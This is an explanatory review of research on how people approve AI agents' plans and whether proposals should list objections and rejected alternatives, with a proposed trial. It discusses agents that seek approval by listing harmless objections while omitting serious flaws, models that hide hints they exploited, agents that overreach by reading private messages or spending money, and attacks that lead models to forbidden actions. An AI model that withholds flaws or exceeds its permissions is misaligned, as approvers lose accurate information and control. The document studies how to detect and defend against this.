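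The chatbots in these experiments were told to promote something, and they weren't choosing objections to their own plans. The experiments also can't show whether rewarding models teaches them to choose objections selectively. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a closer test, in which they rewarded models for exploiting hints and the models then rarely mentioned the hints, but this is still quite different from learning to pick weak objections.

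A tester could check directly whether an agent withholds serious objections to its own plan. The tester would plant evidence of a serious flaw in the firm's files, confirm from the agent's record that it had read the relevant page, and ask it for the main objection to its plan. A fresh copy of the agent would then get the same files, plan and question, but be told that another agent wrote the plan. If only the second answer mentions the flaw, the agent can recognize the problem but leaves it out when the plan is its own. Repeating the test on the model before and after training on approvals, with the operator's instructions removed, would show whether the training was responsible.

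### AI advice that admits a weakness

There is some evidence that AI systems, like advertisers, can gain from admitting faults. In an online experiment with shopping chatbots, two-sided recommendations made people more inclined to buy, but only if the chatbot wrote in a warm or competent style. *Positive Effects of Negative Disclosure* (2025) concludes that negative product reviews written by AI can help build consumers' trust, although their effect depends on the product and the influencer.

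An AI can also admit a limit by declining to advise. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions. Some received advice on every decision. Others learned that the AI advised selectively, and it withheld advice on randomly chosen decisions. The advice was equally good in both groups, yet people who rated themselves as financially expert accepted more of it when the AI sometimes withheld advice. People who rated their expertise as low tended to accept less.

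So when an AI shows restraint, people can become more willing to accept the rest of its advice, even if that advice is no better. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to people making fewer tiring comparisons between the AI's view and their own, not to their finding the AI more credible. The experiment included only appropriate advice, so it could not show whether people would also have accepted more bad advice. Accepting more of the appropriate advice seems to have improved the self-rated experts' decisions.

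### Objections without an answer

Objections may make a plan more persuasive only when the agent also answers them. If the agent had to state specific objections that the approver could check, and leave them unanswered, the plan might not become more persuasive. Allen's and O'Keefe's results give this some support, since messages that raised opposing arguments without answering them persuaded slightly less than messages that ignored them. The same may be true when an AI expresses doubts about itself. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes earlier research in which AI answers that expressed uncertainty in the first person reduced people's reliance on them.

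People can rely less on an AI without getting better at judging when to rely on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with AI advice. A standing disclaimer, highlighting of words with high model uncertainty, and advice that only implied its answer each reduced overreliance in some conditions. None generally helped people tell when to rely on the AI, and some people became more confident after relying on it badly.

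Showing people disagreement within an AI's advice hasn't helped them judge it either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested displays that split the advice into parts that could contradict each other, each based on a different kind of data. The displays changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect. Across the experiment, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those.

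The evidence for checkable objections is better. In another experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when there were links to sources or when the explanations of those answers were visibly inconsistent. According to research cited in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations stop people accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. "Recovery takes a day, according to page 4 of the provider's terms" meets that condition better than "recovery may be slower". But a reference can also impress people who never open it. O'Keefe found that messages which named their sources were slightly more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.07 across 13 studies.

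Banning answers may also lead an approver to refuse a sound plan, because some objections have good answers that the approver wouldn't hear. A ban would give an agent that seeks approval more reason to choose weak objections, because serious ones would hurt its plan most if left unanswered. In its first statement, the storage agent had already named a specific, checkable drawback without answering it, but it didn't mention the contract.

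## Should AI proposals have to state rejected alternatives and objections?

An employer could require every agent that proposes a plan to add a statement of objections, and a regulator could require it of all employers. The case for doing so rests on five premises:

1. Approvers miss flaws because they see only the case for a plan.
2. Someone can state the plan's main flaws.
3. The statement will be specific and honest.
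4. Approvers will read it, and it will make them refuse flawed plans more than sound ones.
5. The gain exceeds the cost.

A requirement to state objections can fail at several steps, and the failures compound. Suppose that statements mention the serious flaw in half of all flawed plans, that approvers read 60% of statements, and that they refuse 70% of the time when they have read about a serious flaw. These rates are invented and each seems respectable, but together they mean that the requirement stops 21% of the flawed plans that approvers would otherwise have accepted. If statements mentioned every serious flaw, that figure would rise only to 42%.

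### Why approvers miss flaws

Many approvers miss flaws in plain view. When Anthropic replaced a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, 86% of testers approved it. They only needed to read the screen to see the problem, without anyone arguing the other side. If inattention is the problem, adding rejected alternatives and objections could make it worse by lengthening the proposal.

Inattention can't explain everything, though. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people approved far fewer unsafe requests when the screen also showed the user's original instruction and the agent's earlier steps. They took more than twice as long over each decision, so they were evidently using the added information. The participants were volunteers in a 20-minute session, and an employee on the fiftieth request of the day may behave differently.

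The premise therefore holds for approvers who are paying attention but lack facts. It needs a small correction, because information helped those volunteers, and none of it was presented as an argument against the request. The contract clause would help the approver of the storage plan just as much in a plain list of relevant documents as under the heading "objections".

### Whether anyone can state the main flaws

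An agent normally fixes the serious flaws it finds, so those that remain are mostly ones it missed and can't report. Somebody else could write the statement instead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people accept AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Second opinions were among the few measures that helped. Explanations based on examples or on features of the case had no effect, nor did showing the AI's uncertainty. But 20 of the 22 experiments used people without relevant expertise, and most involved choosing between fixed answers, so the results are only a rough guide to approving plans.

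Another reply is that an AI that has found no flaw in its proposal can still list what it did not check. Lumbroso describes a convention that requires an agent to name what it did not verify when it reports finished work. In the storage example, "I did not read the customer contracts" would be more useful than the objection about slow recovery.

An agent may fail to identify the contracts as relevant, in which case it won't list them as unread. Software can partly make up for this by using the agent's log to list the files it opened. A colleague from the legal department might then see at once that the contracts are missing. One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues was trusting the agent to have searched thoroughly, but added, "I can't really check that."

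### Getting specific and honest statements

An AI seeking approval for its plan has an incentive to list harmless objections, and the reasons it gives for rejecting an alternative may have had little to do with its choice. Telling it to be honest achieves little if nobody can check whether it was. However, reviewers can require it to make claims that someone could test.

Lumbroso proposes that every consequential choice an agent makes should come with a reversal condition, meaning the finding that would have led to a different choice. His format for recording a decision has five parts, which for the storage plan might read:

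> I considered three options: (A) move the records to the cheaper provider, (B) compress them and delete old logs, or (C) change nothing. I recommend A because it saves 30%, while I estimate that B saves 22%. My confidence is medium because I have not tested recovery times or read the customer contracts. I would recommend B instead if a contract restricts where we keep the records, or if we regularly need to recover old files within an hour.

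A reversal condition gives the approver a yes-or-no question, which is easier to act on than a general worry. It also gives a tester a specific change to make before rerunning the agent. Lumbroso warns that people tend to fill this part of the record with other information, such as what they would choose instead or what switching would cost. Both are useful, but the approver can't tell from either when to switch.

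Lumbroso gives an example from software he maintains. A draft record included a recommendation that one option be off by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that the option had been off since 2022, and the recommendation was withdrawn. The record included the grounds for the recommendation, which gave the collaborator something to check. Lumbroso doesn't claim that the format caused the collaborator to catch the error, and he has no controlled evidence that it improves decisions.

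An agent can also satisfy the format without helping anyone. For example, "I would reverse this if the provider went bankrupt before Friday" is specific and testable but useless. Lumbroso himself says that any such format becomes an empty procedure, "a stamp with more boxes", once people fill in the fields and nobody checks them. Specific claims make dishonesty easier to catch, but they deter it only if somebody checks them.

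### Whether approvers use what they read

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how people check the trace of a web-browsing agent, which is the record of the steps it took. In an early round, 12 people judged whether the agent's answers to questions were right. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This is only a loose comparison because the two displays were used with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

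The researchers then built the list into a fuller screen and tested it on 12 other people, who each judged some answers with it and some with the ordinary trace:

| | Ordinary trace | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

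The people who were fooled felt more confident with the new screen. An approver might likewise feel more confident after reading a list of objections and finding none serious enough to reject the plan.

The comparison is inexact because the new screen put green ticks beside requirements the agent believed it had met, including some it had not, whereas a list of objections contains no ticks. With only 12 participants, the rise in confidence is also barely distinguishable from no change. Some participants even asked to see the other paths the agent could have taken and what it had looked for but not found, which are part of what a statement of objections would contain. The study shows that extra material can reassure people without informing them, but not whether objections would do so.

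### Making approvers think first

If approvers skim, software can make them think before they accept anything, an approach called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three cognitive forcing designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI misidentified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Simpler designs showed the AI's advice and explanation immediately, while the three forcing designs respectively required people to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

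When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the simpler designs and 48% with forcing. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the simpler designs and 27% with forcing. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Across all the meals, forcing did not change accuracy. It helped when the AI's advice was wrong, so it must have hurt when the advice was right, probably because people rejected good advice. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best. On the full task, which included choosing the best substitute, forcing clearly improved performance on the meals the AI got wrong only for people who enjoy effortful thinking. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than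 a 30-second wait.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce how much AI recommendations influenced judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and points to "alert fatigue" among doctors.

Approvers still have a good reason to form a view before they read someone else's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology professionals' estimates moved towards an AI's predictions whether or not the system was accurate, and moved further under time pressure. But deciding first can also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which someone's first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident people had been, the less likely they were to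 adopt the AI's answer, even after the analysis controlled for whether the AI was right. Only 27 people took part, and confident people may sometimes have had good reasons to keep their answers.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* tested cognitive forcing functions on plans for writing tasks. Its 214 participants each reviewed five plans, three of which had a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. After giving a first opinion, one group had to identify an assumption behind one step. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed, much like a small premortem. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

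People who looked for an assumption missed the fewest errors, and those who imagined a failed step missed the most. The difference between these two groups was reliable, but neither differed reliably from the people who had only clicked. Doing both exercises was no better than looking for an assumption alone. People still thought the failed-step question was more helpful, which is another reason not to judge a safeguard by how useful it feels.

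Even this modest result is uncertain, because a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found that looking for assumptions made people less accurate than clicking "Proceed". It also reversed which tasks were hard, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards. If they did, the adjusted result would favour looking for assumptions by a clear margin.

### What the requirement costs

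Most plans are probably sound, so the main drawback of the requirement is likely to be that approvers delay or refuse good plans. The approval-screen study allows a rough calculation to illustrate the trade-off. Its displays added evidence about each request, not objections, so the calculation does not predict what stating objections would achieve.

Suppose that people approve plans at the same rates as they approved requests in that study, and that five plans in 100 are flawed. Moving from the conventional prompt to the consequence display, the best of the four, then has two effects:

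bad approvals prevented = 5 × (66/120 − 29/120) ≈ 1.5

extra good plans refused = 95 × (110/120 − 103/120) ≈ 5.5

Before reading time, the change pays if a bad approval costs more than about 3.6 times as much as a wrongful refusal. The median decision also took 17 seconds longer, which adds roughly 28 minutes over 100 plans. Everything depends on how common flaws are:

| Flawed plans in 100 | Bad approvals prevented | Extra good plans refused | Break-even cost ratio | Extra reading per bad approval prevented |
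|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 0.8 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 18 minutes |
| 1 | 0.3 | 5.8 | 19 | 91 minutes |

When the stakes are high, a bad approval can easily do 19 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Refusing a sound storage plan means another round of planning, while approving the flawed one could lose the firm its largest customer. For a plan to rename some files, which anyone could undo in a minute, a bad approval might do no more harm than a wrongful refusal. This comparison supports limiting the requirement to plans that are expensive or hard to reverse.

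The ratios are uncertain because the display led to only seven more refusals of benign requests, which could be chance. If the true increase were 14 percentage points, near the top of the plausible range, the ratio when five plans in 100 are flawed would be about 8.5 instead of 3.6. The ratios also come from a study in which half of the requests were unsafe.

The same paper tested an automatic gate, which takes none of the approver's time. The gate records which files the agent used to make each new file, and blocks any action that would break a restriction the user has stated. In 120 attacks on each of two small open models, the models carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 attacks without the gate, and in 6 and 7 with it. With the gate, each model also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. If one in every 20 tasks were an attack, the gate would break even with approving everything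 if a forbidden action did about 1.5 to 1.7 times as much harm as failing to complete a harmless task.

But the gate can only enforce restrictions it has been given. It could stop the storage plan if someone had entered the rule that records must stay in the country, but it could not determine whether slower recovery is acceptable. The paper suggests that the gate handle clear violations and people review the cases where it lacks evidence. When part of the agent's record was missing, blocking every uncertain case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%.

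### Who should write the statement, and how much

The AI that proposes a plan can list objections with the least extra work and has the details of what it did, but it also has the strongest incentive to list only harmless ones. A second model doesn't have that incentive, though it needs its own access to the firm's files. The approver could also write objections, but not ones that depend on material they haven't read, such as a contract clause.

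These weaknesses differ enough that it makes sense to combine the writers. The approver could read the plan and type one question they need answered before approving it. Only after that would they see a second model's objections, while the agent looked up the answer. This would be less work than Buçinca's participants had to do, since the approver wouldn't have to draw up their own plan, which would defeat the purpose of delegating. Nobody seems to have tested the combination, and over hundreds of plans approvers could start typing questions without thinking.

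The number of objections required also matters. If the rule requires five, the proposer will pad the list, and the serious one may be fourth. A proposer that wants approval and has to give only one can list slow recovery and leave out anything worse. A better rule would require every objection that could justify refusal by itself, with the most serious first, and allow the proposer to report that it found none.

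The rule could require the agent to give the figures behind each rejected alternative and mark anything it did not work out as "not examined". The approver of the storage plan would then know whether the agent had calculated the saving from compression or only mentioned it. The agent's answers to objections could stay hidden until the approver has opened the evidence, since raising an objection and refuting it straight away tends to make a plan more persuasive.

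### Fewer approvals under standing rules

A firm could instead ask people to approve fewer actions. The user writes rules in advance and the software applies them, so the few remaining requests should get more attention. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

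One group approved or refused every action. In another, an AI model approved some actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The group with rules got the least protection. People who judged every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 40% in the group with rules. After adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan added people to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar with those people excluded.

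The rules failed mostly because 114 of the 140 that people wrote were "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent requested approval. People then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules. Writing the rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but didn't reliably save time, and people felt just as much in control as the other groups did.

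Yan's experiment doesn't show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that choosing "ask" had already dealt with the risk. The categories were also so broad that "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride the user wanted. Private information didn't have this problem, since every action involving it in the simulated day was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing the user wanted. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never" for that category, though they couldn't know in advance which actions would come up.

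Standing rules could still work if they are narrow and come from someone who knows the subject, such as a rule that sends any transfer of customer records abroad to the legal department. But a firm would also need a way to find dangers it has not foreseen.

### A trial to separate meaningful approval from ritual

A trial could settle much of this by giving approvers the same plans with different statements of rejected alternatives and objections. To get flaws that an agent really overlooks, researchers could add restrictions to a firm's files, such as a contract that forbids storage abroad, let the agent plan, and keep the plans that violate them. Each flawed plan would have a sound version with identical wording but different files, such as a contract that permits storage abroad. Approvers could open the files, and the software would record whether they did.

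The researchers would assign approvers at random to four groups:

- The plan alone.
- The plan with a generic statement, of the same length as the real ones, that would fit almost any plan ("the migration may take longer than expected").
- The plan with the proposer's own statement.
- The plan with a statement by a second model that has access to the same files.

The generic statement does the most to expose a ritual. If it works as well as the others, approvers are responding to the presence of doubts and not to what the doubts are about. The main measures would be discrimination (d′) and criterion (c):

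| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| All four groups approve the same plans | The statement is a ritual |
| Every kind of statement lowers c but leaves d′ unchanged | People have become readier to refuse, and a plain warning might do as much |
| The proposer's statement raises d′ more than the generic one | Its content helps people tell flawed plans from sound ones |
| Only the second model's statement raises d′ | The objections need an independent writer |
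| The proposer's statement raises approval of flawed plans | The statement gives false reassurance |

Averages could hide the last result, because the benefit of statements that name the contract may offset the harm of statements that omit it. The researchers should therefore report separately on flawed plans whose statements left out the flaw. If approvers accept those plans more often than the same plans with no statement, the requirement does harm when the writer misses a flaw.

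The trial would have to be larger than most in this field. If each person judged six flawed and six sound plans, detecting a rise in d′ of 0.5 (about the difference between the conventional prompt and the consequence display) would take roughly 95 people per group, or 380 in all. This estimate allows for the similarity between decisions made by the same person. The approval-screen study had 20 people per group.

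The study should also last for weeks, and flawed plans should become rare after the first few days. People may read a statement carefully at first but scroll past it by the end of the month, and a single session would miss that change. Some participants should approve such plans for a living and know the firm's contracts, since they are most able to turn a good objection into a justified refusal.
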